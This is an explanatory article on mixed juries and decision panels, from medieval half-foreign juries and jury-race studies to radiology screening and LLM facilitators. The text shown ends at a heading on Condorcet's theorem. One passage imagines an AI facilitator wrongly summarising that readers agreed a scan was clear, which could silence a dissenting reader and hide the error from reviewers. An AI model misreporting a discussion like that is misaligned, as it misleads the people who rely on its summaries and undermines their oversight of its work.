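# Juries and decision panels with mixed membership, from human juries to panels that include machines

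## What a mixed panel is and how its decisions are judged

Small groups make many important decisions. Jurors decide whether a defendant is guilty, and two or three radiologists decide whether a woman should come back for more tests after a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. A mixed panel is a jury, court or committee whose members differ in a way that may affect the decision. The members may be people who differ in something such as race, sex or profession, or they may include both people and machines. A hybrid panel is a mixed panel in which at least one human and at least one machine each give a judgment. Hybrid panels are rare. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which one human judge deliberated with two large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text and can read a case and argue about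 it in ordinary language.

Three radiologists separately read a mammogram with a faint distortion. One calls it suspicious and the other two call it normal. Whether the woman is recalled depends on the verdict rule, which turns individual votes into a decision. She goes home under a majority rule but comes back under a rule that recalls anyone whom any reader flags. The any-flag rule catches more cancers but also recalls more healthy women, which European Commission screening guidance treats as an inherent drawback. Programmes with two readers can reduce these unnecessary recalls by sending disagreements to a third reader or having the two readers talk until they agree. *Breast screening*, the image-reading guidance for England's National Health Service (NHS), requires two readers for every mammogram and, if one person is to settle a disagreement, a third reader of consultant rank.

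Juries have verdict rules too. The Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict* announced that a Scottish jury of fifteen needs ten votes to convict in any new trial from 1 January 2026, up from eight. A nine-to-six vote for guilty is therefore no longer enough to convict.

If a machine replaces the third radiologist and flags the distortion, two of the three votes are now "suspicious", so the woman is called back under the majority rule. The scan, the rule and the other two readers are the same, but the decision has changed. This is a composition effect, a change in the decision caused by who sits on the panel when the case stays the same.

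One scan cannot establish such an effect, since a different radiologist serving as third reader might have flagged it too. Researchers need panels of equal size and either many cases or many panels judging one case. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, compared two radiologists with the same two radiologists plus a machine. That is the right comparison for a clinic thinking of buying the software, but it cannot separate the machine's contribution from the effect of adding any third reader.

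### What a machine can do on a panel

The machine in the example is a voting member, so the panel counts its judgment. It could instead be an adviser, whose opinion the others may ignore, or a facilitator, which steers the discussion without offering a verdict. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) draws a similar distinction between screening systems. In some, the software replaces one of two human votes. In others, it marks suspicious areas on the image and "casts no vote". In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) built a facilitator, an LLM that follows a group's text chat, summarizes what members have said, prompts the quiet ones and argues against an early consensus. It does not have the information needed to identify the correct option.

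The same mistake does different damage in each role. Suppose that the machine reports "normal" for a scan that does show a tumour.

Majority rule limits the harm a machine can do when it votes beside two radiologists, because its vote matters only when they disagree. If both see the tumour, they outvote the machine, and if both miss it, the panel is wrong however the machine votes.

An adviser has no vote, so its influence has no fixed limit. Two radiologists who would each have found the tumour may both look less carefully after reading the machine's report, which is one form of automation bias (using a machine's output in place of one's own checking). An adviser can therefore cause an error in an easy case, where a machine's vote could not have changed the result. If both readers ignore the adviser, it does no harm.

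The error is harder to see when the machine is a facilitator. Suppose it writes in its summary of the discussion that the readers agree the left side is clear. Few people will check this against the image, because it is a statement about what the readers said. The one reader with a doubt may drop it, and anyone who later reviews the votes will find only human errors. A facilitator can also move a decision without getting a fact wrong. In the charity exercise of *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), LLM facilitators shifted where groups sent money without significantly changing how much the members agreed.

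Real systems can fit more than one of these categories. In the screening unit that Lehnen and colleagues studied, the radiologists first read the scans without seeing the software's results, and a flag from either the software or a reader sent a scan to a consensus meeting. The radiologists could see the software's output at the meeting, so the machine began as a voting member and ended as an adviser. In some of the workflows that Sossavi and colleagues review, the machine is the whole panel for the lowest-risk scans, which it clears with no human reading.

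Voting member, adviser and facilitator are coarse categories, but they distinguish whether the machine's judgment counts, which matters most for a verdict. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) makes finer distinctions, counting 17 recurring patterns in 113 papers on LLM-supported decisions, and *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) divides the machine's part in group discussion into moderation, facilitation, mediation and debating. *Who Does What?* also finds that an LLM's output can change with the role people give it, so a designer who turns a voting member into an adviser may get different mistakes as well as different consequences.

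### How members differ

Jurors of different race, sex or class differ in background, so they bring different experience to the same evidence and instructions. A judge and a lay member differ in expertise, as do the experienced and inexperienced readers whom the NHS guidance would ideally pair. In these cases people usually agree on who knows more, and a verdict rule can give that member more weight. Humans and machines differ in kind, which involves several differences at once.

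Humans and machines work from different inputs. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) describes this difference for judges and the tools that advise them on the risk that a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear in court. The tool's prediction is $f(X)$, where $X$ stands for recorded facts such as age, charges and criminal history. The judge's prediction is $g(X, U, \varepsilon)$, where $U$ stands for relevant details missing from the database, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo, and $\varepsilon$ is noise from irrelevant influences, such as the defendant's demeanour or the judge's own tiredness. The functions $f$ and $g$ also differ, because the tool typically applies its formula more consistently from case to case. An LLM that reads a full transcript has much more information than a risk tool, so the gap in inputs is narrower, though a transcript still leaves out how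 a witness looked.

Human and software panel members differ in which errors they make and in how many panels those errors affect. In Lehnen and colleagues' screening unit, all nine invasive cancers that only the software caught were of a low-risk type, while four of the thirteen it missed were of an aggressive one. The numbers are small, but they show why an overall score describes a panel member poorly. Ten radiologists shared the human reading in that unit, while one version of one program read every scan. A blind spot in the program therefore affects every panel, whereas a radiologist's affects only the panels that radiologist sits on.

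A machine also has no stake in the outcome. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that in a democracy those who judge should also be open to judgment, so that a juror can look at the defendant and think that their places could have been reversed. A machine cannot stand trial, so it does not meet this condition. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that this reversibility serves other ends, which a system of machine judges might achieve in another way.

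The remaining difference between human and machine members is answerability. A business student in *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026) held that AI cannot take responsibility for what it says, so it can be a consultant but not a team member. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) adds that people make sense of a colleague's mistake partly through that colleague's reputation and role, and a machine has neither in the ordinary sense. The difference is smaller for jurors than for doctors or judges. For decades the Contempt of Court Act 1981 kept researchers in Scotland from questioning jurors about their deliberations. The Scottish Government announced measures to allow more detailed research from 1 January 2026, but such research does not hold jurors to account for their verdicts, and jurors still answer to their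 oath and conscience more than to any reviewer.

### Standards for judging a panel

When the truth later becomes known, the obvious way to judge a panel is by its accuracy. But a single percentage can mislead. Lehnen and colleagues recorded 115 cancers among 15,356 women, so a panel that cleared every woman would have been right more than 99% of the time and missed every cancer. Researchers therefore count two kinds of error separately. In screening, these are recalling a healthy woman and missing a cancer. In a trial, they are convicting an innocent defendant and acquitting a guilty one. How many of one error to accept to avoid the other is a question of values. Criminal law, for example, treats a wrongful conviction as far worse than a wrongful acquittal.

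Consistency means that similar cases get similar decisions. Researchers can measure it without knowing the right decision, by giving the same case to several panels and seeing how often they agree. It is also the standard on which a machine can most easily look good, because a program that returns the same wrong score for the same scan every time is perfectly consistent.

The quality of discussion can be judged only when panel members talk to each other. For the Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research*, researchers filmed mock juries, and two of them independently filled in an observation sheet for each jury, noting the tone, who took part and how many jurors dominated. Córdova and colleagues looked specifically at whether members shared facts that only they held. A panel can do well on either measure and still reach the wrong decision.

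Decisions are also judged by whether the people they affect accept them, including the defendant, the patient, the losing party and the wider public. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* ties legitimacy to how a group reaches consensus and whose voices shape it, as well as to what it decides. Acceptance does not always rise or fall with the other standards. Participants in that study preferred having a facilitator, although it did not measurably bring them closer to agreement.

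### When nobody knows the right answer

Even in medicine, the truth is only partly known. Lehnen and colleagues counted a cancer as present if a tissue sample confirmed it, and as absent if nobody recommended further tests. A tumour that both radiologists and the software missed was therefore recorded as a healthy breast. Under these definitions, the three readers together were guaranteed to find every cancer, and they found 115 out of 115.

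Bail decisions have the same gap, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the selective label problem. A court can learn whether a released defendant reoffends, but not what a jailed one would have done. These decisions also have an "omitted payoff" problem. A judge who jails a low-risk offender may be weighing punishment or deterrence, in which case a researcher who scores the decision as a bad forecast has misread it.

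Trial verdicts are even harder to check. *AI jury finds teen not guilty* (2025), from the University of North Carolina, describes a mock trial there in which a jury of three AI systems and no humans acquitted a 17-year-old of robbery. In the real case behind the script, a judge had convicted the defendant, and an appeal court upheld the conviction. The question was whether the boy, who stood behind the victim while someone else demanded money, had meant to help. Even a perfect recording of where he stood would not settle what he intended.

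"Correct" has no settled meaning here. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, separates a procedural sense from an omniscient one. In the procedural sense, a verdict is correct if it applies the legal standard properly to the evidence, so a guilty person should go free if the proof falls short. In the omniscient sense, a verdict is correct if a rational observer with perfect information would reach it. The boy's acquittal could be correct in the procedural sense and wrong in the omniscient sense.

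Spencer also shows how far one can get without the truth, given a second opinion. Suppose that judge and jury are each right with probability $p$ and err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

In a study of 290 American criminal trials, researchers asked the judges how they would have decided, and their answers matched the jury's verdict 77% of the time. Setting $a = 0.77$ gives $p \approx 0.87$ or $p \approx 0.13$, because two deciders who are usually wrong can agree as often as two who are usually right. Spencer takes the higher figure but thinks it is probably an overestimate, because judge and jury saw the same courtroom evidence and some of their agreement is likely to be shared error. The same caution applies to using a machine's agreement with human judges as proof of its accuracy, especially if the machine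 learned from judges' past decisions.

Because real verdicts reveal so little, researchers build situations they can control, most commonly mock juries. In the Scottish research, 64 juries each watched one of two filmed trials, a rape or an assault. The films of each trial were identical until the judge's closing words, which set the available verdicts and the majority required. The researchers also varied the size of the jury. Any systematic difference between groups that watched the same trial must therefore come from those features or from chance. Researchers can use the same design to isolate the effect of composition by changing who sits on the jury and keeping the film the same. The design cannot show which jury was right, because the researchers deliberately wrote ambiguous scripts. *Mock Juries, Real Trials* points out that mock jurors also know that there is no true answer and that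 nobody will go to prison. The paper proposes letting mock juries watch and deliberate on real trials, which would remove much of the artificiality but still leave the truth unknown.

Random assignment brings some of the same control to real courts. If chance decides which judge gets each case, then over many cases the judges receive a similar mix, and a lasting gap in their decisions reflects differences between the judges. Random assignment also eases the bail problem, because lenient judges release some defendants of the kind that strict judges jail, and the court then finds out what those defendants do. Researchers must still rely on assumptions about defendants whom even the most lenient judge jails.

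The other solution is to choose a task with a known answer. In a hidden profile task, members can identify the right choice only by pooling facts that each holds alone. Córdova and colleagues asked groups of three to pick the best of three job candidates, each with ten attributes. Every member saw the same four attributes per candidate and two more that nobody else saw, and each member's own information pointed to a different candidate. The best candidate was defined as the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, so the researchers could mark every group right or wrong. A real hiring committee has no such answer key, and a real jury has to weigh the facts as well as gather them.

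### Augmentation and synergy

For tasks with an answer key, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses two further terms to describe what a machine adds. Human augmentation means that the combination does better than the human alone, and synergy means that it does better than both the human alone and the machine alone. In the paper's example, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with a machine's advice, while the machine alone was right 73% of the time. This was augmentation but not synergy, because the machine alone was more accurate than the combination.

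Synergy is the stricter test, but it is not always the relevant one. Vaccaro and colleagues note that law, ethics or safety may rule out leaving a decision to a machine, and then the useful question is whether the machine improves on the humans. For a panel, "the human alone" should mean the all-human panel that would otherwise sit. Two radiologists and a machine must do better than three radiologists to show augmentation, and must also do better than the machine alone to show synergy. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), which calls synergy "complementarity", stresses that it can be established only after the outcomes are known. A screening programme can check its decisions against later biopsies, but a criminal court usually has no later result to check its verdict against.

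## How human juries and courts decide when their members differ

For centuries, until 1870, a foreigner on trial in England could ask for a jury *de medietate linguae* ("of the half-tongue"), made up half of locals and half of foreigners. *Fenians, Foreigners and Jury Trials in Ireland, 1865-70* (Howlin, 2010) traces the idea to medieval lawsuits between Christians and Jews. The Crown taxed Jewish moneylenders heavily, so it had a financial interest in preventing prejudiced courts from taking their property. In a case of 1199–1200, the king granted a double jury of twelve Jews and twelve Christians in exchange for a riding horse and a sparrow-hawk.

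Foreign merchants inherited the privilege after the Crown expelled the Jews in 1290. A statute of 1353 guaranteed them a half-foreign jury in certain trade disputes, and a year later Parliament extended the right to all foreigners, even when the king was a party. England needed foreign traders, and a fair hearing was one way to keep them. In 1414 Parliament required jurors in many cases to hold land, which foreigners could not do. Merchants began to leave, and in 1429 Parliament restored the mixed jury. Howlin adds that trade was shrinking across Europe, so the jury rule may not have been their only reason for leaving.

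According to a legal handbook of 1719, court officials formed such a jury by swearing in English and foreign jurors alternately until it was full. By the nineteenth century the foreigners did not have to share the defendant's nationality. When John McCafferty, an American member of the Fenian movement for Irish independence, went on trial in Cork in 1865, the jury included a Swiss watchmaker, a French professor and an Italian hatter.

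Because English juries had to be unanimous, either the six foreigners or the six locals could stop a conviction. Individual cases cannot show whether this changed verdicts. Giuseppe Sidoli, an Italian, asked for a mixed jury in 1832, and it convicted him of manslaughter. Simon Bernard, a French refugee on trial over a bomb attack on Napoleon III, turned down a mixed jury in 1858, and an all-English jury acquitted him.

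Courts also had to decide who counted as a foreigner. In 1849 a court refused a mixed jury to the Swiss-born Maria Manning because she had become a British subject by marrying an Englishman. *The Jury 'de Medietate Linguae'* (1989) traces how the meaning of "alien" changed while mixed juries existed. Parliament limited the right to a mixed jury to criminal trials in 1825 and abolished it in 1870.

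American courts disagreed about whether they had inherited the half-foreign jury from English law. The Court of Oyer and Terminer at Philadelphia held that four Italians accused of murdering a ship's captain were entitled to one. In *State v. Antonio* (1825), a North Carolina court accepted that the English statute had encouraged merchants to come to England by promising them impartial justice, but refused to apply it. The US Supreme Court declared in 1936 that the Constitution gives no right to a mixed jury. In Britain's colonies, similar rules often protected the rulers. From 1935, a non-native defendant facing the death penalty in the Gold Coast, now Ghana, could have up to four non-native jurors out of seven.

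### Black jurors in Florida's jury pools

Modern researchers have studied whether a defendant fares differently when the jury includes people of the same group. This is hard to determine from seated juries because lawyers help choose them. In an American trial, the court calls a jury pool into the courtroom for questioning. The judge removes anyone who cannot be impartial, and each side may then strike a limited number of people without giving a reason (a peremptory challenge). If lawyers strike Black jurors more often in certain kinds of case, a comparison of seated juries will mix the effect of the jurors with the effect of the case.

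Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2010), in *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials*, avoided this problem by comparing jury pools. In Sarasota and Lake Counties in Florida, software randomly selected people from a list of licensed drivers, then randomly chose which of those who turned up went to each courtroom. It had no information about the defendants, so whether a defendant faced an all-white pool was close to random. The researchers checked this by testing whether the pool's make-up was related to the features of the defendant and charges. Two of 48 estimates were statistically significant at the 5% level, about what chance would produce.

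The study covered 712 felony trials held between 2000 and 2010, 333 with Black defendants and 379 with white ones. Each trial had a six-person jury drawn from a pool of about 27 people. Few people in the two counties' pools were Black, so 36% of pools had no Black member and most of the others had only one or two.

| Jury pool | Black defendants convicted | White defendants convicted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
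| No Black member | 81% | 66% | 15 points |
| At least one Black member | 71% | 73% | −2 points |

The gap in conviction rates between Black and white defendants disappeared when the jury pool had a Black member. Convictions of Black defendants fell and convictions of white defendants rose. When Anwar and colleagues controlled for the pool's age and sex, the county and the year, the gap was 16 points with all-white pools and still disappeared when the pool had a Black member. Both counties showed the same pattern. It was strongest for drug charges, where the gap with all-white pools was almost 25 points, and it did not appear for property crimes.

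These figures don't show which juries were right, because the researchers could not see how strong the evidence was in each trial. If it was equally strong against Black and white defendants, juries from all-white pools needed less evidence to convict a Black defendant than a white one. If the cases against Black defendants were stronger, some gap in conviction rates would be correct. The figures also come from places where Black people made up less than 5% of the jury pool, and jurors may behave differently where the share is larger.

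### How lawyers' challenges carry the effect

At least one Black juror sat in only 40% of the trials whose pool had a Black member. The effect in the table is an average over all of those trials, including the majority with no Black juror. Anwar and colleagues point to the limited number of challenges to explain how a pool member who is never seated can change a verdict. In Florida each side had three, six or ten challenges, depending on the seriousness of the charge.

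Suppose, for example, that ten white potential jurors are scored from 1 to 10, one at each score, with higher scores meaning a greater readiness to convict a particular Black defendant. The prosecutor strikes the two lowest and the defence lawyer strikes the two highest, which leaves a jury of 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, with an average of 5.5. Now suppose the random draw had produced a Black juror who scored 1 instead of the white juror who scored 6. The prosecutor uses both strikes on the two people who score 1 and has none left for the white juror who scores 2. The jury of 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8 is still all white, but it is less inclined to convict, with an average of about 4.8.

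In Florida, Black prospective jurors were seated about as often as white ones. This makes sense if opinions within each race vary so much that many Black and white prospective jurors fall in the same middle range.

One comparison suggests that pool members matter even when they do not sit on the jury. The racial gap differed about as much between pools with and without a Black member as it did between juries with and without one. If only seated jurors mattered, the pool's effect should have been much smaller, since most pools with a Black member did not produce a jury with one. But this evidence is indirect, because lawyers' choices affect the figure for seated juries.

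Flanagan (2018), in *Race, Gender, and Juries*, studied lawyers' challenges to potential jurors in North Carolina. Lawyers adjusted their strikes to the make-up of the jury pool, and the prosecution's strikes raised the conviction rate when the defendant was a Black man. Juries drawn from pools with more white men were more likely to convict Black men relative to white men, which fits the Florida results. The two studies differ on white defendants. In North Carolina, juries drawn from pools with more Black men were more likely to acquit all defendants, as Flanagan also explained in a radio interview carried by KANW. In Florida, having a Black member in the pool was associated with more convictions of white defendants.

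Researchers have studied age this way as well as race. *Down to the Last Strike* (2025) describes later work in which the Florida researchers concluded that juries drawn from pools with more older people convict more often.

### What happened inside the mock juries

Court records show the verdict but not the discussion. For *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, Sommers (2006) filmed 29 six-person mock juries in Michigan. Fourteen were all white, and 15 had four white and two Black members. Sommers used two Black jurors because a lone minority member is especially likely to keep quiet. Most participants were on jury duty at the time. They watched a 30-minute video of the trial of a Black man for sexual assault, in which the hair and semen evidence was consistent with the defendant's but inconclusive. Each juror then voted privately, and the group had an hour to agree on a verdict.

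Jurors' private votes differed between all-white and mixed groups before anyone had discussed the case. In all-white groups, 50.5% of jurors voted guilty. In mixed groups, 33.8% of white jurors and 23.3% of Black jurors did. The members of each group had been sitting at the same table and could see who else was there.

So a mixed jury can differ from a uniform one in two ways. The new members may vote differently from the people they replace, and the existing members may behave differently because the new ones are there. Sommers's figures allow a rough estimate of each. An all-white jury of six would begin with about 3.0 guilty votes on average:

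$$6 \times 0.505 \approx 3.0.$$

If two Black jurors took seats and the white jurors did not change, the number would be

$$4 \times 0.505 + 2 \times 0.233 \approx 2.5.$$

With the white jurors' actual votes in mixed groups, it is

$$4 \times 0.338 + 2 \times 0.233 \approx 1.8.$$

By this calculation, slightly more than half of the fall comes from white jurors changing their votes. The exact shares are unreliable because there were only 30 Black participants, but the change among white jurors is large enough that any account of what mixed juries do should include it.

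White jurors also discussed the case differently in mixed groups. Mixed groups talked for an average of 51 minutes, compared with 38 for all-white groups. They covered 30 of 46 listed case facts rather than 26, and made about four factual mistakes rather than seven. Black jurors did not produce most of this difference. White jurors raised about 5.3 new facts each in mixed groups and 4.3 in all-white groups, while Black jurors raised 4.7. Black jurors did raise more points about race. When someone mentioned racism, another juror objected in all five of the all-white groups where it came up, and in two of the nine mixed groups.

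Sommers could not usefully compare verdicts because only one jury, which was all white, convicted. Sixteen acquitted and twelve failed to agree. The reason for the white jurors' behaviour is also uncertain. Sommers suspects that sitting with Black jurors reminded them to guard against prejudice, but did not measure this and concedes that they may instead have wanted the others' approval. Half of the groups had answered written questions about racism before the trial, and their members voted guilty less often than members of the other groups (34% against 47%). This suggests that a written reminder had some of the same effect as a change in membership.

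### Later experiments

Other researchers have only partly reproduced these results. Hakstian, Evett and colleagues (2022) showed 30 mock juries a civil trial about discrimination in a shop. Half of the juries had two Black members and half had none. The juries with Black members did not talk for longer or consider more facts, but their verdicts did differ from those of the other juries. Sommers's data give little support to the idea that Black members add less in a discrimination case because the case itself makes every jury think about race. In those data, mixed membership made about as much difference whether or not the jurors had answered questions about racism.

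In *Jurors' cognitive depletion and performance during jury deliberation*, Peter-Hagene (2019) placed two people secretly working for the researcher, either both Black or both white, in each six-person jury. The mixed juries discussed more case facts, but only when the defendant was Black. This fits the explanation that white jurors were guarding against prejudice, but not the explanation that mixed company made people more careful about everything.

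Racially mixed juries can discuss evidence better without reaching better verdicts. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Amanda Bergold describes two experiments with Margaret Kovera. In one, 433 Black and white members of the public judged either a strong or a weak case in juries of four to seven. Mixed juries analysed the evidence at a more advanced level, for instance by noticing contradictions in an argument instead of just repeating facts. But they were no better at telling the strong case from the weak one. Juries of every makeup already convicted more readily when the evidence was stronger, which left no room for better discussion to improve the verdicts, though a harder case might have left some.

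The other experiment tested differences unrelated to race. The researchers used a game with Monopoly money to make some of 329 students feel richer and more powerful than others. Groups that mixed richer and poorer players then reasoned more thoroughly than groups whose members were alike. This makes it less likely that the effect depends entirely on white people's worries about racism.

*The Effects of Racial Diversity in Citizen Decision-Making Bodies* (Karpowitz, Mendelberg and colleagues, 2024) analysed the largest experiment, in which earlier researchers had randomly assigned 2,694 people to 449 mock juries. Each jury had to agree unanimously on how harshly to punish a company that had injured someone. Jurors of colour tended to want harsher punishments. After a first round of discussion, white jurors and jurors of colour both privately favoured harsher punishments if their group included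 more people of colour, but juries with more people of colour did not reach harsher verdicts.

Part of the reason is that dissenters of colour had less influence. A juror whose opinion is far from the rest of the group's usually struggles to shift the verdict. *Is diversifying groups enough for minority views to shape decisions?*, the researchers' summary for the Journal of Politics, reports that this disadvantage was about 50% larger for jurors of colour than for white jurors who were equally far from their group. Each had the same formal power to veto a verdict, but white dissenters seem to have had more influence with it.

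In *Race, Voice, and Authority in Discussion Groups*, Elder, Karpowitz and Mendelberg looked for an explanation in transcripts of the discussions. White jurors spoke for longer than jurors of colour, mentioned their own preferences more often and were more likely to speak at pivotal moments. These differences remained when the researchers controlled for education, income and the jurors' opinions before the discussion. Having a second person of colour in the group did not reduce the differences, which is evidence against the idea that one ally is enough. The study combines several ethnic groups that may differ, and most of them have too few people to check.

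This helps reconcile the laboratory results with those from Florida. Adding a member can change opinions without changing the verdict, so an experiment that measures only private votes will tend to exaggerate how much a jury's composition affects its verdict. Lawyers' challenges work in the other direction, since they let a person in the jury pool affect a verdict without joining the discussion.

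### Women on juries

When women first joined English juries after a 1919 change in the law, overall conviction rates did not change, but convictions for sex offences rose. Convictions for violent crimes against women also rose relative to those for violent crimes against men. These findings come from a study by Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, cited in Hoekstra and Street's *The Effect of Own-Gender Jurors on Conviction Rates* (2021).

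Hoekstra and Street asked whether jurors today favour defendants of their own sex. They used 1,481 cases from two other Florida counties, Palm Beach and Hillsborough, and a second source of luck. The court gives each person in the pool a random number, and the jury consists of the first six whom nobody removes. In a pool of 30, the person with the first number has a 38% chance of sitting and the last has a 2% chance. The expected number of women on the jury is therefore

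$$W = \sum_i p_i w_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that person $i$ sits, and $w_i$ is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. Two pools with equal numbers of women can have quite different values of $W$ if the women have low numbers in one and high numbers in the other.

The researchers then estimated

$$\text{Convict} = \beta_1 F + \beta_2 W + \beta_3 (F \times W) + \text{controls},$$

where $F$ is 1 if the defendant is a woman. Here $\beta_2$ is the effect of one more expected woman juror on a man's chance of conviction, and $\beta_2 + \beta_3$ is the effect on a woman's. The difference, $\beta_3$, measures own-sex favouritism. Women jurors who were stricter or more lenient with everybody would change $\beta_2$ and leave $\beta_3$ alone.

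The study found no effect for all charges together. For drug charges, one more expected juror of the defendant's own sex reduced the conviction rate by 30 percentage points, mostly because of how women defendants were treated. The study found no sign of an effect for driving, property or violent crimes. The drug result survived a correction for testing several types of crime at once, but its exact size should be treated with caution because the effect is very large, comes from one type of charge, and only 16% of all defendants in the data were women. The data also include guilty pleas made after the court had assigned a jury pool, so some of the effect may come from defendants or lawyers who guessed from the pool what a jury would do.

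### Panels of judges

Appeal courts differ from juries in that judges are trained to set personal sympathies aside and a three-judge panel can usually decide by majority. Under that rule, one unusual member cannot block the result, and that member's vote matters only when the other two disagree.

If each of the other two judges independently favours the appeal with probability $q$, they split with probability $2q(1-q)$. Replacing a third judge who would favour it with probability $r$ by one who would favour it with probability $r'$ therefore changes the panel's chance of allowing the appeal by

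$$2q(1-q)(r' - r).$$

Since $2q(1-q)$ is never more than one half, the new judge's vote alone can change the panel's decisions by at most half of the difference between the old and new judges. If the other judges tend to agree, they split less often and the effect is even smaller. If replacing one judge changes a panel's decisions by more than this, the colleagues must have changed their votes too.

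Hotchkiss (2013) describes research by the political scientist Jonathan Kastellec, who found that Black judges on the US Court of Appeals were significantly more likely to support affirmative action programmes. These programmes give members of disadvantaged groups some preference in, for example, university admissions. Few federal judges are Black, so their effect on the law depends heavily on whether they influence the colleagues who sit with them.

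Random assignment of cases lets researchers measure panel effects, as random pools did in Florida. Grossman, Gazal-Ayal and Pimentel used it to study criminal appeals in Israel in *Descriptive Representation and Judicial Outcomes in Multi-Ethnic Societies*. Arab defendants were 14% to 20% less likely to go to prison if the panel included an Arab judge, while the panel's composition made no difference to Jewish defendants. If Arab judges were simply more lenient, both groups should have benefited. The result does not show whether the Arab judge cast a deciding vote or the Jewish judges decided differently with an Arab judge present, and both could happen in a single panel decision.

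Judges may influence colleagues on the same court even when each hears cases alone. *Can Racial Diversity among Judges Affect Sentencing Outcomes* treats the racial mix of a whole court as part of each judge's working environment, in addition to the judge's own identity.

### Lay people beside professional judges

In Germany, Croatia and Japan, lay people and professional judges decide some criminal cases together. They deliberate and vote as one group, so members who differ in expertise and rank have to deal with each other directly.

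The verdict rules give lay members substantial power. A German court needs two-thirds of the votes to find a defendant guilty. On a court with one professional and two lay judges, the lay judges can convict even if the professional disagrees. On a court with three professionals and two lay judges, the lay judges can prevent a conviction if both vote against it. Japanese courts normally combine three professional judges with six lay judges for serious crimes, and a conviction needs a majority that includes at least one professional. The lay judges therefore cannot convict on their own, but any five of them can acquit.

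Researchers find it much harder to measure how often lay members change the result than how often they could. If lay judges almost never vote against the professionals, everyone may have read the evidence the same way, or the lay judges may have given in. The professionals may also have moved towards the lay judges during the discussion, in which case the lay judges changed the result even though the final vote was unanimous. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need each member's private opinion before the discussion, which the mock jury experiments collected but courts normally do not.

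Research on ordinary juries gives some reason to expect deference to a professional judge. Karpowitz and colleagues review earlier findings on social class in an appendix. Jurors, especially lower-class ones, were far more likely to see upper-class members as influential. When a speaker had a high-status occupation, people also more often attributed the speaker's persuasiveness to the quality of the argument. A professional judge has that kind of status, as well as legal training and experience of similar cases, and a presiding judge also controls the discussion.

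It is sensible for a lay judge to rely on a professional judge to explain the law of self-defence, because the professional knows the law better. Legal training is a weaker reason to accept the professional's opinion on whether a witness lied, which is the kind of question lay members are there to help answer. It can be difficult to separate the legal explanation from the opinion about the witness when the same person gives both in the same conversation.

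German law tries to limit deference by having the lay judges vote before the professionals and the presiding judge vote last. This prevents a lay judge from just copying the presiding judge's vote, but by then everyone has usually heard the presiding judge's opinion in the discussion. A private vote before the discussion would protect lay members better and provide the missing data on who changed whose mind. Japanese experiments have compared deference to judges with deference to advice from AI, which holds no rank in the court.

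### What could carry over to a machine member

All of these studies tested human members. The effect of new votes extends most easily to a machine that votes, because it depends only on how the member votes and on the verdict rule. On a jury that must be unanimous, for example, a machine could block every conviction by voting to acquit.

Challenges would have the same effect if lawyers could strike machines. A defence lawyer who used a challenge on a system with a record of voting to convict would have one fewer to use on people, so the machine could affect who sat on the jury even after being struck. This effect would disappear if the court chose the system and neither side could object.

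A machine could contribute some kinds of information to a jury but not others. It could remind members of facts they had all forgotten or correct a mistake about the evidence, and neither requires a shared social life. It could also bring up racial profiling, but it could not describe its own experience of being stopped by the police, and part of the argument for mixed juries is that their members have lived through different things.

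The white jurors' private votes in Michigan are the hardest finding to apply to panels that include machines. If those jurors were more lenient because they did not want Black jurors to think them prejudiced, a machine would have the same effect only on people who cared how it judged them or expected it to report what they said. If they were preparing to defend their opinions to someone who might disagree, any member with a different outlook might have the same effect, perhaps including a machine. The Monopoly-money experiment slightly supports the second explanation, since the differences in wealth were artificial and brief. But the students were facing other students, and people may prepare differently for an argument with software.

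A machine has no class or race of its own, and jurors might dismiss it as an outsider. They might also defer to it as they would to a professional judge, especially if the court had chosen it and its statements about the law were fluent. A panel could easily copy the German order of voting by having people vote before they see the machine's verdict.

The half-foreign jury also had a purpose that did not depend on changing votes. It reassured foreigners that some of their jurors also knew what it was like to be a stranger in England. Even a machine that was scrupulously fair to foreigners might be unable to give them this reassurance.

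## How votes combine when members are unequal and make the same mistakes

Studies of real and mock juries seldom show which verdicts were right. Mathematicians instead assume how accurate each member is and calculate how accurate the panel will be. The best-known result, published by the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, concerns a group that chooses by majority between two options, one of them correct. If every member has the same probability $p > 1/2$ of being right, and their errors are independent, then among groups of odd size, larger ones are more accurate, and accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows.

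With three members, the majority is right if the first two are both right, or if they disagree and the third is right. The probability of this is

$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)p.$$

If three people are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. With five such people the figure rises to 83.7%, and with eleven to 92.2%. Majority voting lowers accuracy when each member is right less than half the time. Three people who are each right 40% of the time are right only 35.2% of the time as a group.

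### Condorcet's premises on a hybrid panel

The theorem needs competent members, independent errors and sincere votes, and a panel of people and machines can fall short on all of them.

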